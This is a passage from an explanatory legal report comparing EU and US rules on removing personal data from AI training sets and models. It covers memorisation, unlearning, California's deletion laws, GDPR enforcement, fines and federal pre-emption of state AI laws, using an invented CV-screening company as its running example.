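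*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles the rejected nurse in Munich to know how the hospital used her data to produce her score, but not whose applications trained the model to value twelve years of experience over two. The nurse in Dresden has to rely on the GDPR's general rights to see her data, object to the training and ask for deletion. These rights are much harder to apply once the company has trained the model.

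## Can a person have their data removed from a trained model?

The nurse in Dresden whose 2019 application helped train the CV tool may want the company to remove her data, which could be in three places. The *stored dataset* contains her application as a file, which the company can find and delete. The model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, don't contain this file, but someone may still be able to reconstruct parts of it from them. Her data could also appear in the system's *outputs*. The CV tool outputs only scores, but a chatbot trained on the same applications might output her telephone number.

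Deleting a person's file doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it, and blocking an output changes neither the file nor the parameters. Regulators agree that people have rights over stored data and outputs, but disagree about whether those rights extend to the parameters.

### How a model can memorise a telephone number

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Most of what the model learns is general, for example that "unit" often follows "intensive care". No general pattern predicts the digits of a telephone number, so the model can reliably complete one only if its parameters encode that particular sequence. This is more likely if the number appeared many times in the training data.

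*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines *memorisation* as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's parameters, so that the model assigns them a very high probability. In a common test, researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, enter the first 50 and check whether the model continues with exactly the other 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 99%, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, but at 50% per token it is less than one in a quadrillion. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a model almost never reproduces such a passage unless it has memorised it.

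Short items such as email addresses need more care, because a model can invent a plausible one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counted an output as a leak only if it matched one of 86,689 email addresses or 27,262 phone numbers known to be in the models' training data. These came from the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measured how often models reproduce real contact details. The researchers checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by hand, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each item in the original document. The model chose the most probable token at every step. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, or about 66. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%,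 or 13 items. Memorisation increased with model size and training length.

These rates don't apply to commercial chatbots, which are much larger and usually have filters. The test also used the exact text that came before the phone number, which a stranger often doesn't know. But ordinary prompts were enough, with no need to bypass any protection.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

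*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, concludes that a language model stores no personal data. In its example, the software that prepares text for the model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model contains only numbers that express how such fragments relate to one another. In the authority's view, these numbers lack the targeted link to a person that exam answers and vehicle identification numbers had in cases before the Court of Justice.

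The authority also argues that extracting training text takes expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany. Under the Court of Justice's case law, means of identification that are illegal or require disproportionate effort don't count when deciding whether data is personal. If the authority is right, storing a model isn't processing under the GDPR and nobody can demand deletion from its parameters. People would still have rights over the training data, what users type into a system and what the system produces.

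The argument that a model stores only fragments, which don't identify anyone, is unconvincing. Single letters in a telephone directory don't identify anyone, but their order does, and a model that completes an email address correctly has preserved that order. The argument that extracting personal data takes too much effort is better, but it depends on the model. Extraction takes far less effort with Pythia, which anyone can download and whose training data anyone can look up, than with a commercial chatbot whose maker keeps the model and its training data secret.

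Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Some models clearly aren't, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data from the parameters or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

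Because this standard protects each person, a low average risk isn't enough. A model that reproduces the contact details of 13 people out of 483 fails the test for those 13 if someone could reasonably be expected to enter the text that produces those details. Access also matters, because an employer that sees only scores can't make the CV tool print an application, but the company has the parameters and could examine them directly. The company can therefore claim that its model is anonymous only if it has tested whether applications can be extracted, for example by entering the first half of several thousand applications and checking whether the underlying language model reproduces the rest.

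The opinion leaves authorities much room to disagree. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and predicts that national authorities will diverge. Germany's authorities already stress different things. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated when opening a consultation on AI models that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

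### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

If the company had no legal ground for using the 500,000 scraped profiles, Hamburg's data protection authority would hold only the company responsible for the violation, and an employer could keep using the tool. The EDPB's answer depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

If the model isn't anonymous and the company itself keeps using it, the authority has to judge whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing step. If the authority orders the company to delete the data, it also can't keep processing them in the model.

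The EDPB expects a German employer to check whether the training was lawful before using the tool. The employer should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and should check more thoroughly when the risks to the people whose data was used are greater. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk tool must also declare under the AI Act that the tool complies with EU data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but the employer can't treat it as proof.

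If a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the training broke the law. Authorities can still act against the training itself. This exemption gives companies a good reason to make their models anonymous, which protects people from leaks of their data. But it may also let a company keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to use.

National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

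### California: what can the system output?

California addressed the question in Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008), which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The act states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The test therefore depends on what a system can output, regardless of how it stores the information.

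An earlier draft went further than the final act in two ways, both described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" (weights are also called parameters). It also would have stopped companies from treating information as publicly available if they had collected it from websites with automated mass extraction.

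The act's final wording leaves unclear whether a company has to change the model when someone requests deletion. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that the act doesn't define "systems", and that a system includes more than the model, such as its user interface. They also cite a legislative analysis that suggests four ways to comply: leaving the person's data out of training, fine-tuning the model, changing its parameters directly, or filtering inputs and outputs, which would leave the parameters unchanged.

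The staff of California's privacy agency saw AB 1008 as confirming existing law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, wrote that businesses must answer requests to access, delete and correct personal information in AI systems too. The memo doesn't explain how a business should delete personal information from a model.

California's test and the EDPB's can lead to different results when a company filters a model's output. Suppose a chatbot has memorised a nurse's phone number, and its developer reliably blocks that number. In California, the developer could argue that the system is no longer capable of outputting it. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the model may still contain personal data, because authorities must also consider what someone with direct access to the parameters could extract.

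AB 1008 also keeps the public-information exemption. If the nurse had published the number on her own website, it probably wouldn't be personal information under California law, even if the chatbot gave it to everyone who asked.

### Erasure and objection under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand, on certain grounds, that a company erase their data. The most useful grounds here are that the company no longer needs the data for its purpose, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected to the processing. Exceptions protect freedom of expression, legal claims and, under certain conditions, scientific research and statistics. The right applies whether the company got the data from the person, a hospital or a website.

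Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, but only for reasons specific to their situation, and the company can refuse on compelling grounds. While the company considers the objection, the person can demand under Article 18 that it do nothing with the data except store it. An objection made before training can therefore keep someone's data out of the model, at least until the company has decided. After training, the same objection raises the question of whether the model's parameters contain the data.

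The EDPB therefore recommends leaving some time between collecting a dataset and training on it. It also suggests that companies let people opt out without giving a reason, erase data on request even where none of the legal grounds for erasure applies, and let people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can investigate and try to remove the data. These voluntary measures count in the company's favour in the balancing step.

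A company can't refuse to remove personal data because removal is too difficult. Francis and colleagues quote an EDPB task force on ChatGPT, which held that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance with GDPR requirements". This principle is easier to apply to a dataset than to a model, because a company has to erase personal data from a model's parameters only if the parameters contain any.

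The AI Act gives no right of removal, and nobody in a dataset can rely on its data-quality rules to get their data out.

### Deletion under state law, and California's SB 923

The state privacy laws don't require people to give a reason for requesting deletion, but they differ in which data the right covers. In Utah and Iowa, it covers only data the person provided to the company. In Virginia, it also covers data the company obtained elsewhere, but the company may keep that data if it stops using it for most purposes.

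California's deletion right has so far covered only information that a business collected from the person. If an employer bought extra details about an applicant from a data broker, it could keep them after deleting her CV. Senate Bill 923 (SB 923) closes this gap. The governor approved it on 27 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB923*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

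In the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, people can request deletion of any personal information that a business has collected "from or about the consumer". The business has 45 days, extendable to 90, as it does for an access request. It must also tell its service providers to delete the information, and tell any company that bought it to do the same unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A service provider doesn't have to act on requests that people send it directly, so an applicant whose CV the invented company holds only on behalf of an employer has to ask the employer.

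SB 923 keeps the existing exceptions. A business may retain information that it reasonably needs to:

- complete a transaction or provide something the person asked for
- protect security
- repair errors in existing functions
- exercise free speech or another legal right
- comply with a state law on access to electronic communications
- carry out certain public research with the person's informed consent
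- use the information internally in ways the person would expect
- comply with a legal obligation

The exception for internal use matters most for AI training. Like California's minimisation rule, it depends on what people expect. It might therefore help a hospital that improves its own ranking of recent applicants, but it would hardly help a scraper, which has no relationship with the people in its data.

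SB 923 also lets a business keep a record of the request and the minimum data it needs to make sure the information stays deleted. A company that scrapes data needs these records because its next scrape would otherwise collect the deleted profiles again.

CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) lists Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey as states that already require companies to delete all non-exempt information about a person. The table compares people's rights when a company obtained their data from another source.

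| Right | Covers data from other sources? | Does the person need a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, erasure (Article 17) | Yes | One of the legal grounds must apply |
| GDPR, objection (Article 21) | Yes, if the company relies on legitimate interest | Yes, from their own situation |
| AI Act | No right of removal | – |
| California, until the end of 2026 | No | No |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, unless public | No |
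| Virginia | Yes, unless public, but the company may stop most uses instead of deleting | No |
| Utah and Iowa | No | No |

### One request to more than 650 data brokers

AI developers can also buy personal data from brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Under California's Delete Act, residents can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the state opened on 1 January 2026. Brokers have had to collect and process these requests at least every 45 days since 1 August, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. WilmerHale reports that a 2026 law, AB 883, shortens this interval to 30 days.

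According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the platform hashes each email address or phone number, turning it into a scrambled code, so brokers don't get a readable list of names. The same input always produces the same code, so a broker can hash its own records the same way and look for matches. If it finds one, it must delete all its non-exempt information about that person, and do so again if it later collects more. If the details match several people, it only has to stop selling the data.

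By early October 2026, about two months after DROP began processing requests, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up for it, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. These figures don't show how much data the brokers still hold, because brokers can keep public records and information that people gave them directly.

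DROP can reduce the personal data that developers can buy for future training, but it doesn't remove anything from a model or from a dataset that a developer has already bought. People can at least find out which brokers supply developers of generative AI. In *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), CalPrivacy reminds brokers that they must declare whether they sold or shared data with such developers in the past year. The declaration doesn't have to name the developers, so someone who wants to use SB 923 against them still has to guess who they are.

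### Retraining, unlearning and filters

A company that wants to go beyond deleting someone's data from its stored files has three main options, with different effects.

| Method | Stored dataset | Parameters | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the file | Removes the data | No change | No change |
| Retraining without the data | Requires deletion first | Removes their influence | Can no longer reproduce them from memory |
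| Machine unlearning | No change | Reduces their influence, but this is hard to verify | Usually reproduces them less |
| Output filter | No change | No change | Blocks what the filter recognises |

A developer can reliably remove the data's influence only by deleting the data and retraining the model from a point before it was trained on them. For the largest models, this is far too expensive to do for each request. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an estimate that GPT-4 took four to seven months to train.

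The company with the CV tool is in a much better position because it used the applications and profiles only to adapt an existing language model. It can go back to that model and repeat the adaptation. It already retrains the tool every few months, so it could collect deletion requests and remove those people's data from the dataset before the next retraining. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond, plus two more for complex or numerous requests, so a company that retrains every quarter could often meet the deadline.

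Another way to reduce the computation needed for retraining is to split the dataset into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their results. Deleting one CV then means retraining only one of the 20 models. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this method in 2019. However, each model learns from less data, which can make the combined result less accurate.

*Machine unlearning* is an attempt to achieve the effect of retraining by changing the existing parameters. In its simplest form, the developer reverses the training for the unwanted text, so that each adjustment makes the model less likely to produce it, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. Ideally, nobody could tell the result from a model that had never trained on the unwanted text.

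In tests published in 2025, unlearning methods fell well short of this. Weijia Shi and colleagues used eight methods to try to remove news articles and Harry Potter books from language models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods stopped the models from reproducing the text to some degree. But with all except one, an outsider could still detect signs that the model had trained on the text or that someone had tried to remove it. Many also made the models worse at other tasks, and the methods worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they do in practice.

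Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge removed from a model can come back. They tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, and the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter with only 4 bits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid most of its effect.

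Both teams used models much smaller than today's commercial ones, and newer methods may work better. But the results show why a developer can't prove deletion just by asking the model a few questions. The developer would have to test the model in the form customers use, after compression and any further training.

Output filters are cheap and quick to add. OpenAI, for example, lets people ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. But Francis and colleagues point out that to keep blocking someone's details, the company has to keep enough of that information to recognise it. A filter on a name also affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", because one of OpenAI's tools had flagged the name by mistake. And if a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can run the model without the filter.

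A filter would be pointless for the CV tool, which doesn't output any text from the profiles. A nurse who objects to any use of her data needs the company to delete her profile and retrain the model.

### A scraped profile in Leipzig and in Fresno

Suppose a nurse in Leipzig learns that her public professional profile was among the 500,000 the company scraped. She sends the company the profile's web address, so it can find her data even if it has removed the names. She also tells the company that a violent former partner is looking for her.

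This is a strong objection under Article 21. The company would have to show compelling grounds for keeping one profile out of 500,000, and it is hard to imagine any. The company has to delete the profile and should keep only the information it needs to skip that profile in its next scrape, such as a scrambled version of the web address.

If she objected only because she dislikes the idea, her objection would be weaker, but she could still demand erasure on other grounds. She could do so if the company has finished training and no longer needs the profile. She could also do so if the company cannot prove that its interest in scraping outweighed hers, because the processing would then have been unlawful from the start.

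Whether she can also demand a change to the model depends on whether its parameters contain her personal data, which regulators disagree about. In Hamburg's view they don't, so she has no right to a change. Under Opinion 28/2024, the company first has to show that nobody could reasonably extract her data from the model. If it can't, her right to erasure would logically cover the model too, although the EDPB doesn't say how a company should carry out the erasure. The most practical solution would be to train the next version without her profile, and the company should retire the old version soon afterwards.

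A nurse in Fresno with the same kind of profile has much weaker rights under California law. If she asks for deletion in December 2026, the company can refuse because it collected the profile from a website and not from her. SB 923 removes that ground from 1 January 2027, but the company has a stronger one. She made the profile public herself, so it generally isn't personal information under California law, and the right to deletion doesn't apply. The right would apply if she had shown the profile only to her contacts. It would also apply to any score or prediction that the company derived from the profile to profile her. DROP wouldn't help her either, because the company sells a tool and not the profiles, so it probably isn't a data broker.

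She should write to the company under the GDPR instead. Because the company is based in the EU, she has the same rights to erasure and objection as the nurse in Leipzig. If a competitor based only in California had scraped the same public page, she would probably have no right to make it delete anything.

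## Who can enforce these rules, and with what powers?

If the company ignores the nurse in Fresno, she can complain free of charge to a data protection authority in the EU. A complaint under the AI Act would go to a different authority, one that enforces that Act. In the US, she would depend mainly on a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. California is the only state that also has a dedicated privacy agency.

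### The AI Act: the Commission for models, national authorities for systems

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The makers' duties had started a year earlier, but the Commission couldn't order corrections or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It uses these powers through its AI Office.

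*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can escalate a case. The office can first demand documents, such as the technical file. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model, with outside experts and access to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the maker to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the EU market. The maker can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and take no further action.

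Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum also applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for those violations.

Only companies that build on someone else's model have an express right to complain to the AI Office. The company with the CV tool could complain if the language model's maker withheld the information required by Annex XII, but a nurse who suspects that the model contains her CV has no express right to complain to the Office.

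National authorities supervise most other AI systems, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). A national market surveillance authority therefore supervises the CV tool. The authority can read the technical file and the training data, inspect premises, obtain source code as a last resort and take the tool off the market. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority.

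Under the AI omnibus proposal, the AI Office alone would supervise AI systems whose makers also built the underlying general-purpose model, according to Christoph. This wouldn't affect the invented company, which uses another firm's language model. If that firm launched its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise it.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. Their choices vary widely. Spain set up a new AI agency, Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy, and Ireland named 15 existing bodies. The delay matters little so far for hiring tools, because the duties on them start only in December 2027, but it matters more for the bans and the transparency rules, which already apply.

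### The GDPR: one lead authority

Data protection authorities can fine a company, demand documents, enter its premises and order it to stop processing personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB confirmed that they can also order a company to erase an unlawful training set or even the model. Losing the model could cost a company that sells one tool more than any fine.

Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, when a case affects several EU countries, the authority where the company has its main establishment takes the lead. Suppose the company has its headquarters in Vienna and the nurse in Dresden complains to Saxony's authority. That authority passes the case to the Austrian authority, which investigates and drafts a decision. Other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If they and the Austrian authority can't agree, the EDPB issues a binding decision.

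Many of the largest technology companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, have their EU headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority leads the cases against them. Having one lead authority spares companies 27 separate investigations, but a slow one can hold up a case for the whole EU. Christoph contrasts the AI Office's central powers with the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. To address the delays, a new EU regulation will give lead authorities 15 months for most cross-border cases from April 2027, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

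Enforcement can bypass the lead authority. Another authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, and a person or consumer group can go to court, as the consumer association did against Meta in Cologne. A company with no establishment in the EU can't use the one-stop shop, so any national authority can act against it.

### The US states: attorneys general and one privacy agency

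In California, the privacy agency CalPrivacy and the attorney general both enforce the CCPA. The agency can issue subpoenas, audit businesses and impose fines itself, while the attorney general has to sue for penalties. A business doesn't have to pay both for the same violation. In July 2026, CalPrivacy began its first audit of an entire sector, examining how delivery, transport and other gig platforms handle customers' and workers' data (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*).

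AB 2013, California's law on training data documentation, names no enforcer or penalty. The attorney general can enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Elsewhere, the attorney general enforces the general privacy law, sometimes with local prosecutors. Attorneys general can also use older laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which have no exemption for job applicants or public information. Eight of them used such laws to sue OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over its safety claims for ChatGPT, Zweifel-Keegan reports. An attorney general could therefore still sue a company that lies about scraping profiles, even if the state's privacy law doesn't cover the company.

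Some states require a *cure period*, during which a company can correct a violation before the authority may sue. Virginia's 30-day period is permanent. Colorado's general privacy law provided a 60-day period until the start of 2025, and California guaranteed businesses 30 days until 2023.

| Law and enforcer | Powers to investigate | Maximum penalty | Guaranteed cure period | Can individuals sue under it? |
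|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models: AI Office | Documents, model tests, source code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: national authorities | Technical file, training data, inspections | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No | No |
| GDPR: data protection authorities | Documents, data, premises | €20 million or 4% of turnover | No | Yes |
| CCPA: CalPrivacy and attorney general | Subpoenas, audits | $2,663 per violation; $7,988 if intentional or involving children under 16 | No | Only over certain data breaches |
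| Colorado, SB 26-189: attorney general | Subpoenas | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030 | No |
| Virginia's privacy law: attorney general | Demands for documents and answers | $7,500 per violation | 30 days | No |

The maximum fine under both EU laws is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but the AI Act applies the lower amount to small firms and small mid-caps. A start-up with €5 million in turnover therefore risks at most €150,000 for breaking the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, but up to €20 million under the GDPR.

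Both EU laws let member states decide whether to fine public bodies, and Germany largely exempts its own from GDPR fines. A public hospital that misuses the CV tool may therefore receive an order to stop but no fine.

### The largest possible fines for the CV tool

The invented company has a yearly turnover of €200 million and is too large for the lower caps.

| Violation | Percentage of turnover | Fixed amount | Ceiling |
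|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: no legal ground, or ignoring people's rights | 4% = €8 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| GDPR: no DPIA, poor records or poor security | 2% = €4 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| AI Act: using a banned practice | 7% = €14 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| AI Act: breaking a provider's high-risk duties | 3% = €6 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| AI Act: giving an authority misleading information | 1% = €2 million | €7.5 million | €7.5 million |

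The fixed amount is higher in every row, as it is for any company with less than €500 million in turnover, so the percentages matter only for larger firms. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion.

A company can violate both the AI Act and the GDPR with the same training set. An authority setting a fine under the AI Act must consider any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same activity, but the Act doesn't rule out a second fine.

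The AI Act's list of violations that carry the 3% maximum fine does not include failing to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the Munich hospital skips the assessment, any penalty depends on German law.

In California, the maximum penalty depends on how the authority counts violations. Suppose the employer never tells its 40,000 yearly applicants what data it collects, which the CCPA already requires. At the amounts in force in December 2026, the maximum is $2,663 if the missing notice counts as a single violation. If it counts as one violation per applicant, the maximum is 40,000 × $2,663 = $106.5 million. If every one of those violations was intentional, it is 40,000 × $7,988 = $319.5 million, more than five times the employer's yearly revenue of $60 million. The amounts rise with inflation, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

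Regulators are unlikely to fine a hospital group five times its revenue. Fines under the GDPR must be proportionate, and authorities must consider how serious a violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to limit the damage. California's agency must consider good-faith cooperation, and many US cases end in a settlement. The Polish company's original fine for failing to inform business owners was about 1% of the €20 million ceiling.

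### Compensation can exceed the fine

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though the person has to prove they suffered it. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of one's data can be enough, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate compensation.

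If all 500,000 people in the company's scraped profiles won €100 each, the company would owe €50 million, two and a half times the maximum GDPR fine. But few people sue over €100, and most don't know that the company has their profile. The sum becomes realistic only if a consumer group or law firm collects thousands of claims.

The AI Act gives people no claim for compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law or the GDPR instead.

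Californians can sue under the CCPA only if poor security exposes certain data, such as social security numbers or medical information. They can claim $107 to $799 per person and incident. They can't use it to sue a company for training on their CVs without proper notice. The state's legislature largely kept to public enforcement in 2026. Of the AI and privacy bills that WilmerHale reviewed, only the one on chatbots for minors created a new right to sue, for children who suffer actual harm. Another bill abolished private claims under the state's old wiretapping law over certain kinds of online tracking.

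Illinois's biometric law is an important exception because it lets people claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving a financial loss. A company that computes face templates from 20,000 Illinois residents' profile photos without consent could therefore owe at least $20 million, far more than it would for using the text of the same profiles.

### Colorado: 60 days to cure and 0.4 of a post

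Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new duties on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the office must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030.

If a hospital in Denver rejected 350 nurses without sending any of them the required explanation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million, at $20,000 per nurse. If it then sent all 350 explanations within 60 days of the attorney general's letter, it would probably pay nothing. But the explanations might arrive months after the hospital had filled the posts, too late to restore the nurses' chance of a job. The statute doesn't define what counts as a cure in such a case.

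A cure period makes the most sense for honest mistakes under a new law, such as a notice that omits the tool's version number. It also gives a careless employer a reason to wait for the attorney general's first letter before complying. The exception for knowing violations limits this tactic, but the attorney general must prove that the employer knew.

The statute creates no private right to sue, but it leaves existing ones intact. A nurse who believes that the tool disadvantaged her because of her ethnicity can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law. The company that made the tool shares the liability only if the hospital used the tool as the company intended or marketed it. The Colorado General Assembly declared void any contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's share of the discrimination, so the company can't win customers by promising to cover all their discrimination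 claims. Either side can still buy insurance.

The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional post, or two days a week. The act covers employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and schools of every size. If each complaint took 20 hours, one person working those hours could handle about 40 a year.

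The department can also use its existing consumer protection lawyers, so enforcement isn't limited to 40% of one person's time. But judging by that figure, the legislature expected little extra work. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered, so it will be possible to check whether the legislature was right.

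### How many people enforce the other laws?

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on research and industrial policy rather than supervising models. According to Christoph, the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to test them. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

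California's privacy agency had about 50 staff in 2025, or one for about every 780,000 of the state's roughly 39 million residents. The Irish data protection authority had around 250 staff at the end of 2024, but it leads cases on behalf of people across the EU. The EU has some 450 million people, so that is one employee for every 1.8 million.

These ratios are crude, since California also has its attorney general and Ireland can draw on other EU authorities. Staff numbers also don't measure an authority's willingness to use its powers, but they affect which violations it is likely to find. An authority can spot a missing privacy notice remotely, but it needs engineers, system access and several weeks to check whether a company deleted 500,000 profiles before retraining its model.

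Developers that signed the AI Office's voluntary code of practice can expect fewer requests for information than those that didn't, such as Meta. This lets the office concentrate its small staff on fewer companies, but it also means less scrutiny for the many large developers that signed.

### Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law, an effect known as *pre-emption*. A president can't repeal a state law by order. Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

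- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)) and must deny the states concerned certain federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, had to explain when that law overrides state rules on AI outputs.

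The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion, according to S&P Global. The order targets a part that states don't need for building networks, which Lawfare estimates at over $21 billion. The legality of the changes that freed up this money is in dispute.

The FTC proposed its policy statement in the summer of 2026 and took comments until 31 July. The statement's premise, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), is that a company may be deceiving its users if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards an ideological goal. The FTC says a state law that forces companies to do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It cited Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an example, but Stateline points out that Colorado had already repealed the provision in question.

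EPIC (2026) objects that the FTC has no authority to override state laws and hasn't shown how obeying them deceives anyone. Even if the FTC were right, its theory would hardly affect the rules compared here, because a duty to delete a CV, explain a rejection or list the sources of training data doesn't require a company to change a truthful output.

### Two lawsuits, and no state law struck down

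The administration first went to court against a state AI law in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the state's 2024 AI Act violated rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, and interfered with interstate commerce, according to HR Dive. The Justice Department challenged the act's exception for algorithms that promote diversity or redress past discrimination.

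Colorado replaced the act before the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) had ruled on an injunction, so the duty the administration objected to ended without the administration winning in court. It's hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, since the state had been trying to rewrite the act since 2025.

On 27 July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, five days before the law took effect. The Justice Department supported the company with a statement of interest, a filing in which the government gives its view without joining the case (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).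 The court held that the public interest clearly favoured the state, and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared irreparable harm. These rulings don't decide whether the law is constitutional.

Neither case concerned a privacy law. The two cases and xAI's separate, pending appeal over California's training data law suggest that companies with good lawyers can create uncertainty for a state, but that federal support doesn't guarantee them an injunction.

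### Bills that would override state law

Congress could override state AI laws more directly. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

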